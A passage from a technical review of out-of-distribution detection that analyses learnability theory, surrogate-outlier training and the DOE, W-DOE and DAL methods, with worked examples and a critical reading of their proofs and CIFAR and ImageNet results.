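where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The risk here counts both misclassified ID inputs and missed outliers. The bracket is therefore a regret, and learnability means that worst-case regret vanishes with enough ID data. It is also the joint kind of regret, which includes the ID loss, and not the outlier-only kind in DOE and W-DOE.

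### Why no detector works for every kind of outlier

If the set contains every possible distribution, OOD detection is not learnable, because outliers may overlap with ID inputs. For example, suppose ID inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 4 and outliers are whole numbers from 3 to 6, equally likely within each group. If 20% of inputs are outliers, the best rule accepts 3 and 4 and gets 10% of inputs wrong. If 80% are outliers, the best rule flags 3 and 4, again with 10% wrong. A learner with only ID examples sees the same data in both cases, so it must use the same rule in both. Accepting both numbers has a regret of 0.30 when outliers are common, and flagging both has a regret of 0.30 when they are rare. Flagging only one of them has a regret of 0.15 in either case. More ID data won't reduce any of these figures.

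Switching to AUROC, which does not depend on the share of outliers, doesn't solve the learner's problem. Suppose ID inputs are A or B with equal probability, and the outliers are either all A or all B. If they are all A, ranking B as more likely to be ID than A gives an AUROC of 0.75, and the opposite ranking gives 0.25. The ID data don't reveal which case holds, so the learner cannot guarantee more than 0.50.

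Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection often remains unlearnable even when ID inputs and outliers never overlap. For fully connected networks, detection over all such separated distributions is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small digital images formally satisfy this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, and no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

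The negative results stem partly from the definition of learnability, which requires one sample size that suffices for every distribution in the set. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider *non-uniform* learnability, where the necessary sample size may depend on the distribution. Several of the negative results become positive under this definition, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases.

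Suppose, for example, that ID inputs fill a stretch of the number line except for one narrow hole, which contains all the outliers. A hundred examples are typically about a hundredth of the stretch apart, so a hole narrower than that looks like a chance gap. A large enough sample will reveal any particular hole, but the size needed grows without limit as the hole narrows. This is still better than detection being impossible at any sample size, but in practice the designer doesn't know how wide the hole is, and so doesn't know whether the sample is large enough.

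Fang and colleagues also identify conditions that restore learnability in the original sense. When there are finitely many ID distributions, OOD detection is learnable if and only if a condition they call compatibility holds. Roughly, the model class must contain a single model that is nearly the best possible on both the ID data and every outlier distribution that could accompany them. No such model exists for the overlapping numbers above. The theory is more encouraging for images when the outliers differ clearly from the ID data in both content and style, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier, but it gives no reason to expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

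### What training on surrogates estimates

Surrogate outliers supply some of the missing information. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive what a model learns from them if it has unlimited data and enough flexibility to minimise the expected risk exactly. The simplest case is a network that only has to tell ID inputs from surrogates. Its best possible output is the probability

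$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{s}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{s}}$ are the densities of ID inputs and surrogates, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the surrogates relative to the ID data. This probability rises with the ratio $p_{\text{ID}}(x)/p_{\text{s}}(x)$, so both rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95. If the outliers in use follow the surrogate distribution, the ranking is optimal.

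If they don't, the choice of surrogates can decide everything. Take ID inputs from $N(0,1)$ again, with $\lambda = 1$ and a detector that accepts an input when $q(x)$ is above one half:

| Surrogates | Accepted inputs | $q(-4)$ | $q(1)$ | $q(4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(4,1)$ | $x < 2$ | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.0003 |
| $N(-4,1)$ | $x > -2$ | 0.0003 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $N(1,1)$ | $x < 0.5$ | 0.989 | 0.378 | 0.029 |
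| Half $N(4,1)$, half $N(-4,1)$ | $-2.17 < x < 2.17$ | 0.0007 | 0.991 | 0.0007 |
| Uniform from $-10$ to $10$ | $-2.04 < x < 2.04$ | 0.003 | 0.829 | 0.003 |

A detector trained with surrogates on the right gives an input at 4 a probability near 1 of being an outlier, while one trained with surrogates on the left gives the same input a probability near 0. The disagreement is not due to a training error, since each detector estimates its own ratio correctly.

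Uniform noise works well here because outliers on a line can lie in only a few regions, but it works badly for photographs. Learning to tell photographs from static teaches a network little about telling one kind of photograph from another. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by their ID density is equivalent to training a discriminator against uniform noise, which helps to explain why estimated densities have been poor detection scores for images.

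The ratio is also undefined where both densities are zero. No training example of either kind falls there, so the loss does not directly constrain the network's output, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Outlier exposure estimates something slightly different, because it has no separate output for "ID or not". Its ideal prediction for class $k$ is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(k\mid x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K},$$

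where $p_{\text{ID}}(k\mid x)$ is the probability of class $k$ given that $x$ is an ID input. (The earlier 0.833 for lookalikes of ID inputs is an instance of this formula, with $K=2$ and $q=2/3$.) MSP is then

$$\frac1K + q(x)\Big[\max_k p_{\text{ID}}(k\mid x) - \frac1K\Big],$$

which combines the density ratio with class confidence.

This can reverse a ranking. With ten classes, suppose an ambiguous photograph of a cat has $q = 0.90$ and a largest class probability of 0.50, while a pickup truck has $q = 0.44$ and a largest class probability of 1. Ranking by $q$ correctly puts the cat first, but the ideal OE model gives the cat a lower MSP (0.46) than the pickup (0.50).

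So class confidence distorts the score if the surrogates match the real outliers, but otherwise it makes the score less dependent on the surrogates, which could easily be worth the distortion. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that OE, a plain discriminator and related methods performed similarly when trained in the same way. The theory describes an ideal limit, and according to the paper, convergence to it can be arbitrarily slow.

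### An opponent who chooses the outliers

An older line of work avoids surrogates by letting an opponent choose the outlier distribution. In 2006 Ran El-Yaniv and Mordechai Nisenson analysed "single-class classification" as a game of this kind. The learner knows the ID distribution completely and tries to accept as few outliers as possible while rejecting at most a fixed share of ID inputs, say 5%.

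If an unrestricted opponent chooses the outliers, the learner can do no better than to ignore the input and reject 5% at random, which catches 5% of the outliers. If the learner always accepted some input, the opponent would make every outlier that input, and the learner would catch none.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore also studied opponents who must keep a minimum KL divergence from the ID distribution. Suppose ID inputs take a common value 90% of the time and a rare value 10% of the time, and the divergence must be at least 0.51. At least half of the outliers must then take the rare value. A deterministic rule that may reject at most 5% of ID inputs still catches no outliers, because rejecting the rare value would reject 10% of ID inputs. But the learner can reject the rare value half of the time, which rejects exactly 5% of ID inputs and at least 25% of the outliers. The advantage of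 randomising was one of their main findings. Under suitable conditions on the opponent, the best deterministic rule rejects the inputs with the lowest ID density, which is the ranking that a discriminator against uniform noise would learn.

The result depends mostly on how the opponent is restricted, and requiring a minimum KL divergence is a weak restriction for continuous inputs. An opponent could concentrate all the outliers in a tiny region of ordinary ID inputs and still produce a very large KL divergence. A useful restriction must keep outliers away from ID inputs, not just require the two distributions to differ. W-DOE and related methods instead restrict the opponent by distance from the surrogates.

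### Guarantees for outliers near the surrogates

Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance between the surrogates and the real outliers, and let $L$ be the most that the outlier loss can change when an input moves by one unit of distance. (A loss with a finite $L$ is called Lipschitz.) Write $R_{\text{O}}$ for the outlier risk on the real outliers and $\hat h$ for the trained model. In the W-DOE paper, Wang and colleagues bound the joint loss $R_{\text{ID}}(\hat h) + \lambda R_{\text{O}}(\hat h)$ for both kinds of training. With high probability, it is at most

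$$\text{OE: } \min_h\big[R_{\text{ID}}(h)+\lambda R_{D_{\text{s}}}(h)\big] + \lambda L d + e_1,$$

$$\text{W-DOE: } \min_h\big[R_{\text{ID}}(h)+\lambda\,\mathrm{WOR}_\rho(h)\big] + \lambda L\max(d-\rho,\,0) + e_2 + b.$$

Here $\mathrm{WOR}_\rho$ is the worst OOD regret over the Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the surrogates, and $b$ is the lowest loss any model could reach on the real outliers. The sampling errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ shrink as the inverse square root of the size of the smaller dataset. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $e_2$ is a third larger than $e_1$.

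The OE bound grows in proportion to the distance $d$. The W-DOE bound doesn't grow over the first $\rho$ units of distance, but its minimum term is higher because it covers a larger set of outliers.

Wang and colleagues had already proved a very similar guarantee in 2023 for distributional-augmented OOD learning (DAL), which minimises worst-case risk over the same kind of ball. Their guarantee uses the largest risk in the ball in place of $\mathrm{WOR}_\rho$ and has no $b$ term. For the KL loss, regret measured on outliers alone equals risk, so $b$ is zero and the two guarantees differ only in their sampling errors. These theorems therefore give no reason to prefer regret to risk.

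The central step of the proof is short. For a radius smaller than $d$:

1. Build a mixture that contains a real outlier with probability $\rho/d$ and a surrogate otherwise. With $d=3$ and $\rho=1$, a third of it consists of real outliers.
2. This mixture lies at distance $\rho$ from the surrogates, just inside the ball, and at distance $d-\rho$ from the real outliers.
3. Worst-case training limits the loss on every distribution in the ball, including the mixture.
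4. Turning the mixture into the real outliers moves its inputs by $d-\rho$ on average, and each unit adds at most $L$ to the loss.

If $\rho \ge d$, the ball contains the real outliers, so the bound needs no added term. For OE, the radius is zero, so the added term uses the full distance $d$.

The same mixture gives another guarantee, which doesn't involve $L$. A share $\rho/d$ of the mixture consists of real outliers, and the loss on the rest cannot be negative. The risk on real outliers is therefore at most $d/\rho$ times the worst-case risk in the ball.

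### What different radii guarantee when $d = 3$

The drawback of a larger ball is easiest to see in an example where the minimum can be computed exactly. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 5, with all ID inputs at 0, all surrogates at 5, and all real outliers at 2, so $d=3$. The detector gives each input $x$ an outlier score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. Its ID loss is $g(0)$, its outlier loss is $1-g(x)$, and $\lambda = 1$. The score can change by at most 0.5 per unit, so $L=0.5$.

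An opponent with radius $\rho$ can move a share $\rho/5$ of the surrogates all the way to 0, where they are indistinguishable from ID inputs. No detector can avoid a joint loss of $\rho/5$ in that case, and a good one loses no more than this. Ignoring sampling error, the guarantees are:

| Radius $\rho$ | Best training loss | $L\max(3-\rho,0)$ | Guaranteed joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OE) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
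| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A detector that flags every input has a joint loss of 1, as does one that flags none, so the guarantees for radii of 0, 1 and 5 are no better than what these useless detectors achieve.

The best radius in the table equals $d$, and this holds generally if every allowed model has the same limit $L$. Widening the ball by one unit raises the best training loss by at most $\lambda L$. It lowers the distance term by exactly $\lambda L$ until $\rho$ reaches $d$, and by nothing afterwards. The guarantee therefore cannot worsen as $\rho$ rises to $d$, or improve after that. Wang and colleagues remark in the W-DOE paper that a larger radius gives a tighter bound, which is true for the gap between the real loss and the best training loss but not for the real loss itself. The DAL paper describes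 the trade-off explicitly.

Actual detectors can do better than these guarantees. Any $g$ with $g(0)=0$ and $g(5)=1$ satisfies OE training in this example. One such detector flags nothing below 3 and misses every real outlier. Another has the same average loss on the surrogates, but it flags everything from 2 upwards and catches every real outlier.

Worst-case training can distinguish the two detectors, even with $\rho = 1$. Against the bad detector, the opponent only has to move surrogates from 5 to 3, so it can move half of them and cause a loss of 0.5. Against the good one, it can cause a loss of only 0.2. For any radius strictly between 0 and 5, every detector with the best training loss has a loss of at most 0.6 on the real outliers. The guarantee without $L$ gives the same figure for radii up to 3, since $\frac{3}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\rho}{5} = 0.6$. In this example, a small ball already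 gives all of the provable benefit, which the bound in the table does not show.

### The one-dimensional simulation

Wang and colleagues illustrate their W-DOE theorems with normal distributions of standard deviation 0.5. ID inputs have mean $-2.5$ and real outliers have mean 0.5. The surrogates have mean 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, so their distance $d$ from the real outliers is 1, 2 or 3. OE puts the boundary halfway between the ID and surrogate means, at $-0.5$, 0 or 0.5, so the detector misses about 2%, 16% or 50% of the real outliers.

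The calculation for worst-case training keeps the surrogates at 3.5 and moves the boundary towards the ID data by the radius. Radii of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 reduce the share of missed outliers from 50% to about 27%, 12% and 4%. This may overstate the benefit. If the opponent shifts every surrogate by $\rho$, the halfway point moves by only $\rho/2$, and the shares fall only to 38%, 27% and 18%.

The simulation illustrates the theorem but does not test it, because it counts errors with a 0-1 loss, which jumps at the boundary and so has no finite $L$. The real outliers also lie between the ID inputs and the surrogates, where moving the boundary towards the ID data catches more of them. Real outliers with a mean of 6.5 would be just as far from the surrogates at 3.5, but the OE boundary would already catch practically all of them. The same distance can therefore occur with an error of 50% or almost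 zero, and the bound has to cover the worse case.

### How much the guarantees depend on their assumptions

The proof assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the input, meaning that moving an input changes the loss by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The DAL theorem states this assumption correctly, but the W-DOE paper justifies it for changes in the network's weights, which is a different property. This gap is easy to repair because a ReLU network with bounded weights is also Lipschitz in its inputs. However, $L$ can be large. If each of ten layers can double the distance between two inputs, the standard estimate of $L$ for a ten-class network is close to 1,000. A distance of 0.01 would then raise the guaranteed upper bound on the outlier loss by about 10. For comparison, a two-class model that is 99% sure of a class on every outlier has a loss of 1.6.

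The theory's best radius, $d$, is also unknown. Estimating it would require a sample of the real outliers, and a designer who had one could train on it directly. For DAL, Wang and colleagues used held-out validation data to choose the radius from values between 0.01 and 100. But held-out surrogates have the same distribution as the training surrogates, so the distance between the two is zero, and they provide no estimate of how far away the real outliers are. W-DOE uses a fixed penalty on movement instead of a radius. Both methods measure movement in the network's internal features, so the same nominal distance covers different images as those features change during training.

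The W-DOE paper treats the term $b$ as negligible, which, as noted earlier, fits poorly with its argument for regret. If $b$ were substantial, regret training could have the better guarantee only when the real outliers were easier to fit than the hardest ones in the ball. The proof would also need a correction, because it applies a lemma about risk to regret. Moving to another distribution can change both the model's loss and the best achievable loss, so the factor $L$ could become $2L$. With the KL loss, $b$ is zero, so neither the condition nor the correction matters.

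A more practical limitation is that all of these bounds concern a training loss, which can disagree badly with FPR95. Take two classes, $\lambda = 0.5$, and two detectors that always get ID inputs right:

| | Confidence on ID inputs | Confidence on outliers | Joint loss | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.999 on 94%, 0.59 on 6% | 0.60 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Detector B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0% |

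Detector A's joint loss is about a seventh of detector B's. But to accept 95% of ID inputs, A has to accept inputs with confidence as low as 0.59, and every outlier scores higher than that, so A accepts them all. B is far too confident about outliers but still ranks them all below every ID input, so it can accept 95% of ID inputs and reject every outlier. Even a tight bound on the joint loss would therefore not show which detector catches more outliers.

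## Controlled comparisons of regret, risk and random perturbation

The case for regret therefore depends on experiments that change the objective and keep everything else fixed. The experiments that come closest are in the papers on DOE, W-DOE and DAL, which share a lead author, Qizhou Wang. Their results are easy to misread without knowing what each method does to a network during training.

### Changing the weights instead of the inputs

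DOE is meant to train on outliers that the surrogates lack, yet it never generates an image. It perturbs the network instead. Each layer multiplies its input vector $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. Suppose the weights change from $W$ to $W(I+\alpha A)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ is a square matrix and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Then

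$$W(I+\alpha A)\,z = W\,\big[(I+\alpha A)\,z\big].$$

The left side applies new weights to the old input, and the right side applies the old weights to a new input. For example, if a unit computes $2z_1 - z_2$, raising its first weight to 2.2 makes it output 1.2 for the input $(1,1)$, which is what the original unit would output for $(1.1, 1)$. Training the perturbed layer on old outliers can therefore replace training the original layer on new ones. Wang and colleagues call this implicit data transformation.

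The identity is exact for one layer, but the "new input" there is a vector of internal features, not an image. To get an image, the proof carries the transformation back through the network layer by layer, under assumptions that real networks don't satisfy. It requires square, invertible weight matrices, but most networks change width between layers. It also ignores units that ReLU has set to zero. ReLU never outputs a negative number, but $(I+\alpha A)z$ can contain one, in which case no image could have produced the transformed features.

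The perturbation DOE uses is also more general than the one in the theory. DOE adds a matrix $P$ to $W$, which matches the formula only if $P = WA$ for some $A$, so some weight perturbations correspond to no transformation of the input. For example, if a layer has one input and two units, both with weight 1, any change to the input affects both units equally, but a weight perturbation can change just one of them.

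### An error in the proof that the data change

The DOE paper also tries to prove that the transformed outliers follow a different distribution. Let $M = I+\alpha A$, and let $f$ be the density of the original features. The proof gives the KL divergence between the original and transformed features as $\log|\det M|$. To get this, it compares the original density at $z$ with the transformed density at $Mz$. But a KL divergence compares two densities at the same point, and the correct expression has a second term:

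$$\mathrm{KL} = \log|\det M| + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim f}\big[\log f(z) - \log f(M^{-1}z)\big].$$

Stretching a single $N(0,1)$ feature by 10% gives a divergence of 0.095 by the paper's formula and 0.0085 by the correct one. For a 1% stretch, the paper's formula overstates the divergence about a hundredfold. The W-DOE paper repeats the error.

The conclusion still holds, though. If all eigenvalues of $A$ are positive, as the theorem requires, applying $M^{-1}$ repeatedly shrinks every vector towards zero. Any distribution that $M$ leaves unchanged is also left unchanged by $M^{-1}$, so all its mass must be at zero. The transformed features therefore follow a new distribution, but for small perturbations it is much closer to the old one than the proof implies.

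A companion lemma is meant to show that deeper networks produce stronger transformations, but it establishes only that *some* deeper network does at least as well. This is trivially true because one can add a layer and leave it unperturbed.

A new distribution helps detection only if it brings training closer to the outliers met in use, and the theorem doesn't establish that it does. The transformed features might even resemble ID inputs. Wang and colleagues assume that they remain valid outliers because nothing in the objective pulls them towards the ID data. That reasoning seems doubtful, because the search is for features on which the classifier is confident, and classifiers are usually confident on ID inputs.

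### One training step in DOE

In the notation used so far, DOE's ideal objective is

$$R_{\text{ID}}(W) + \lambda \max_{\|P\|\le 1}\Big[R_{D_{\text{s}}}(W+\alpha P) - \min_{W'} R_{D_{\text{s}}}(W'+\alpha P)\Big].$$

The practical version replaces the bracket with the gradient-based regret estimate, which measures how far the model's outputs on the surrogates are from uniform. For CIFAR, Wang and colleagues start from a network trained on ID data alone for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and fine-tune it for ten more. The first five of these are a warm-up with ordinary OE. After that, each step goes as follows:

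1. Draw 128 ID images and 256 surrogate outliers, and set $P=0$.
2. Compute the regret estimate on the surrogates and take its gradient with respect to $P$. This single gradient is the whole search.
3. Rescale the gradient to norm 1, and blend it into a moving average with weight $\beta = 0.6$, so that 60% comes from the current batch and 40% from earlier ones.
4. Pick the strength $\alpha$ at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.
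5. Compute the ID loss at the ordinary weights $W$ and the outlier loss at the perturbed weights, then use the gradient of their sum to update $W$.

DOE perturbs the weights only temporarily. Suppose a model has one weight, $w=1$, and the outlier loss is $w^2$. Ordinary training uses the gradient at 1, which is 2. With a perturbation of 0.1, DOE uses the gradient at 1.1, which is 2.2, but still subtracts the step from 1. After training, DOE discards the perturbation and scores inputs with MaxLogit.

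The paper also tests a worst-case-risk version, in which step 2 uses the gradient of the outlier loss itself. Everything else stays the same, so the comparison is designed to isolate the effect of this change.

### What W-DOE and DAL change

DOE limits the size of the weight perturbation, but a small change in weights can move some features a long way. W-DOE therefore penalises feature movement. For each surrogate, it subtracts $\gamma$ times the squared distance between the penultimate-layer features before and after the perturbation. This penalty approximates a Wasserstein-ball constraint.

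W-DOE also starts each search from the running average of earlier perturbations, whereas DOE starts from zero. The penalty depends on this change because it would have no effect in DOE's one-step search from zero. At zero, the features have not moved, so the squared distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

Wang and colleagues train W-DOE on CIFAR for 15 epochs, including 10 of warm-up. For ImageNet, they list six epochs in total and six of warm-up. This is presumably a misprint, since it would leave no epochs for the worst-case search and reduce the method to plain OE.

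DAL uses worst-case risk and directly perturbs each surrogate's feature vector separately, rather than the weights. Wang and colleagues add a tiny random displacement to each vector, then take ten gradient steps to increase its outlier loss minus a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of distance. They raise $\gamma$ for the next batch if the average movement exceeds the chosen radius $\rho$, and lower it if the average is smaller. With $\rho=10$ and the CIFAR-100 settings, an average movement of 12 raises $\gamma$ by 0.01. They then update the whole network using the displaced features and a batch of ID images.

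| | DOE | W-DOE | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity the search raises | Regret estimate, squared after averaging | Regret estimate, squared before averaging | Outlier loss |
| What it perturbs | Weights | Weights | Features of each outlier |
| Shared between outliers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on the search | Size of the weight change | Penalty on feature movement | Target for average feature movement |

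### Regret against risk on CIFAR-100

The most direct test of regret is the DOE paper's comparison of its regret and risk versions. The ID data are CIFAR-100, and the surrogates come from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Results are averaged over five test sets of outliers: house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. The regret version has an FPR95 of 25.74% and an AUROC of 94.25%, compared with 30.33% and 94.01% for the risk version. Regret's FPR95 is therefore 4.59 points lower, but its AUROC is only 0.24 points higher.

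The paper reports no repeated runs of the risk version, so one has to judge the difference against the variation in the regret version's results. Eight of the paper's tables of single results include the regret version at its default settings, with FPR95 between 25.11% and 25.80%. The risk version's FPR95 is well outside this range. But its AUROC of 94.01% is within the range of the same eight results, 93.77% to 94.50%.

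A ninth table, which gives DOE's average over five runs for each test set, conflicts with the headline results. Across the test sets, its figures average to an FPR95 of about 29.3% and an AUROC of 94.0%. By these figures, regret beats risk by one point on FPR95 and ties with it on AUROC. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the tables. On house numbers, the five runs have a mean FPR95 of 28.47% with a standard deviation of 0.35, while the headline result is 19.20%. Some setting must have differed, or one of the tables contains an error.

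The 25.74% printed beside the risk result is a more natural comparison for it than the five-run average. However, an undocumented difference changed DOE's FPR95 by about four points, nearly as much as switching from risk to regret did. The comparison is weak evidence for the regret estimate because it was run only once, on one dataset, and shows almost no difference in AUROC.

The reason for any advantage is also unclear. It cannot be the squaring in the regret estimate, because squaring the batch average only multiplies the gradient in DOE's one-step search by a number, which step 3 removes by rescaling. Squaring does have an effect in W-DOE, which squares before averaging.

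For two classes, one can calculate how strongly each outlier pulls on the search, as the rate at which the searched quantity rises with the gap between the outlier's two logits:

| Logit gap | Worst-case risk | DOE | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 2.13 |

Compared with risk, DOE puts more emphasis on moderately confident outliers, and W-DOE puts more on the most confident ones. Both methods outperform OE on CIFAR-100, so neither emphasis can fully explain the improvement.

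### Where the 20-point gain comes from

The headline result for CIFAR-100 is that DOE lowers FPR95 from 45.68% to 25.38%. But the OE figure uses MSP and the DOE figure uses MaxLogit. The paper's other results make it possible to take the difference apart:

| Training | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | MSP | 45.68 | 87.61 |
| OE | MaxLogit | 35.95 | 92.42 |
| OE with Gaussian weight noise | Not stated | 32.78 | 91.25 |
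| OE with uniform weight noise | Not stated | 32.50 | 91.55 |
| DOE, worst-case risk | MaxLogit | 30.33 | 94.01 |
| DOE, worst-case regret | MSP | 30.50 | 92.75 |
| DOE, worst-case regret | MaxLogit | 25.38 | 93.97 |

Changing only OE's score to MaxLogit removes 9.73 points of the 20.30-point gain, nearly half. If one changes the training first, the change of score accounts for 5.12 points instead. In either order, a substantial part of the gain comes from the score rather than from worst-case training.

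How much of the improvement comes from the search depends on which score the random-noise versions used, which the paper doesn't report. If they used MaxLogit, random noise accounts for a little over three points, searching by risk adds a little over two, and searching by regret adds almost five. If they used MSP, the right comparisons are OE at 45.68% and DOE at 30.50%, so random noise would account for about 13 of the 15 points and the regret search for only about two.

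The AUROC figures fit the second reading better. Under MSP, noise improves both metrics, but under MaxLogit it would improve FPR95 and lower AUROC by about a point. The DOE paper's table of noise results also lists OE's MSP figure, 45.68%. This evidence isn't conclusive, but it leaves open the possibility that most of the benefit comes from perturbing the weights in almost any direction.

The perturbations may also differ in size. The Gaussian version draws a value with standard deviation 1 for every weight. The network has roughly 2.2 million weights, so this noise has a norm of about 1,500 before it is multiplied by $\alpha$, while DOE limits the norm of its perturbation to 1. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the noise. A fair test of the search would compare it with random perturbations of the same size, using the same score.

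### Results with matched scores and repeated runs

There is better evidence that the methods as a whole improve on OE. In the W-DOE paper, Wang and colleagues ran OE, DOE and W-DOE with five random seeds each and used MaxLogit throughout. The table gives means and standard deviations:

| | OE | DOE | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 6.02 ± 0.13 | 5.60 ± 0.28 | 4.77 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 98.49 ± 0.03 | 98.68 ± 0.12 | 98.82 ± 0.09 |
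| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 35.17 ± 0.25 | 26.48 ± 0.98 | 23.55 ± 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 93.14 ± 0.03 | 93.74 ± 0.28 | 94.37 ± 0.19 |

On CIFAR-100, every DOE run has a lower FPR95 than every OE run, and every W-DOE run has a lower FPR95 than every DOE run. DOE's reduction of almost nine points from OE is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. AUROC rises by only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement is on inputs near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

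On CIFAR-10, by contrast, DOE improves on OE by only 0.4 points, and the two sets of runs overlap. The original DOE paper found a much larger gap, 11.07% for OE against 5.15% for DOE, both with MaxLogit. DOE's figure is similar in the two papers, so the change is mainly in the OE baseline. The sixth test set added in the later experiments cannot explain this change, because even if OE had made no errors on it, OE's average would have fallen only to 9.2%.

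W-DOE's further gain is harder to assign to one cause because W-DOE adds a feature penalty and also changes the regret estimate, the starting point for the search and the training schedule. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with making training more stable, but the standard deviation on CIFAR-100 falls only from 0.98 to 0.94, a difference too small to distinguish from no change with five runs. They also describe DOE and W-DOE as less stable than OE, whereas the DOE paper reported smaller spreads for DOE than for OE on both CIFAR datasets.

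For ImageNet, the DOE paper reports an average FPR95 of 71.25% for OE and 59.83% for DOE, again with MaxLogit for both but without repeated runs. The improvement varies widely between test sets. With OE scored by MSP, DOE lowers FPR95 from 66.38% to 34.67% on textures and from 78.31% to 55.87% on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. It lowers FPR95 by less than three points on Places365 scenes and raises it slightly on SUN scenes, from 80.10% to 80.94%.

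The DAL paper re-ran DOE on CIFAR-100 with a different surrogate set, 80 Million Tiny Images, and found much less benefit. FPR95 was 43.14% for OE, 40.95% for DOE and 29.68% for DAL. The advantage of DOE over OE evidently depends on the surrogates or on other details of training. DAL minimises worst-case risk and beats DOE, which uses regret, by 11 points here, although DAL uses MSP, the weaker score in the DOE paper's comparisons. A method can therefore do well without regret, but this result doesn't show that risk is the better objective, because DAL also searches in a different space and moves each outlier separately.

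The DAL paper has the same lead author, so its re-run is not an independent replication. There seem to be no independent replications of the comparison between regret and risk, though the appendix of a later paper could contain one.

### Robust training that stays near the surrogates

The DOE paper also compares its method with three established forms of robust training, all applied to the outlier term on CIFAR-100. Optimisation over a chi-squared set of distributions gives an FPR95 of 46.93%, a Wasserstein method 42.85%, and adversarial training on the images 45.24%. The paper doesn't clearly state which detection score these results use either. OE's FPR95 is 45.68% with MSP and 35.95% with MaxLogit, so the three methods make little difference if they were scored with MSP, but raise FPR95 by 7 to 11 points if they were scored with MaxLogit.

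The chi-squared method can only reweight the surrogates, so it cannot cover a kind of outlier that they lack. In practice, it subtracts a cutoff from each loss, sets negative results to zero and squares the rest. Because the gradient of a square is proportional to the amount being squared, a surrogate's influence on the training step grows in proportion to its loss above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, surrogates with losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 have influence in the ratio 0 : 1 : 4. The DAL paper points out that every set defined by an *f*-divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence, is limited to the surrogates in the same way.

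Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for the failure of the Wasserstein method, but a Wasserstein ball is not limited in this way. The version in the DOE paper penalises how steeply the outlier loss changes when the pixels change, which makes the loss flatter very close to each surrogate, but it never moves an input. A poor result with this approximation is weak evidence about Wasserstein balls in general.

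Adversarial training makes only small changes to pixel values, so a photograph of a chair is still a photograph of a chair. DAL applies a related idea to internal features, where a displacement can change what the input appears to be, and it works far better. This suggests that the space searched matters at least as much as the choice between risk and regret.

### Sensitivity to settings and the cost in accuracy

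DOE's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 depends heavily on the strength of the weight perturbation. With a fixed strength of 0.1 it is 53.20%, far worse than OE's. It is 27.29% at 0.01, 31.75% at 0.001 and 32.72% at 0.0001. Drawing the strength at random from these four values gives 25.20%, better than fixing it at any one of them.

These results also give a rough idea of how noisy single runs are. A strength of 0.0001 should leave the network practically unchanged, so adding it to the strengths sampled at random should make little difference. Yet FPR95 improves by 2.4 points when 0.0001 is added to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and worsens by 2.3 points when it is added to 0.01 and 0.001. Differences of two or three points between single settings are therefore weak evidence that one setting is better.

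The length of the warm-up matters less, as long as it ends early enough. FPR95 stays between 24% and 26.2% with one to seven warm-up epochs out of ten, then rises to 29.01% with eight and 36.05% with nine. With ten, the search never runs, so DOE becomes OE with MaxLogit. This provides a useful check on the baseline, since the result, 35.33%, is close to the 35.95% that the paper reports for OE with this score.

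Giving the moving average more memory also helps. FPR95 is 23.12% with $\beta=0.3$, compared with 25.11% at the default of 0.6 and 27.25% with no memory. The improvement may partly come from smaller perturbations, since averaging perturbations that point in different directions makes the result smaller. Neither the default $\beta$ nor the default of five warm-up epochs is the best value in its table, which fits the paper's statement that Wang and colleagues chose settings on validation data and not on the test outliers.

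DOE classifies almost as accurately as OE. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 94.58% for OE and 94.18% for DOE, and on CIFAR-100 it is 75.33% and 74.51%. On ImageNet the two differ by at most 0.01 points. The original networks, trained without outliers, reached 94.28%, 73.98% and 74.55% on the same three datasets.

### New outliers or ordinary regularisation

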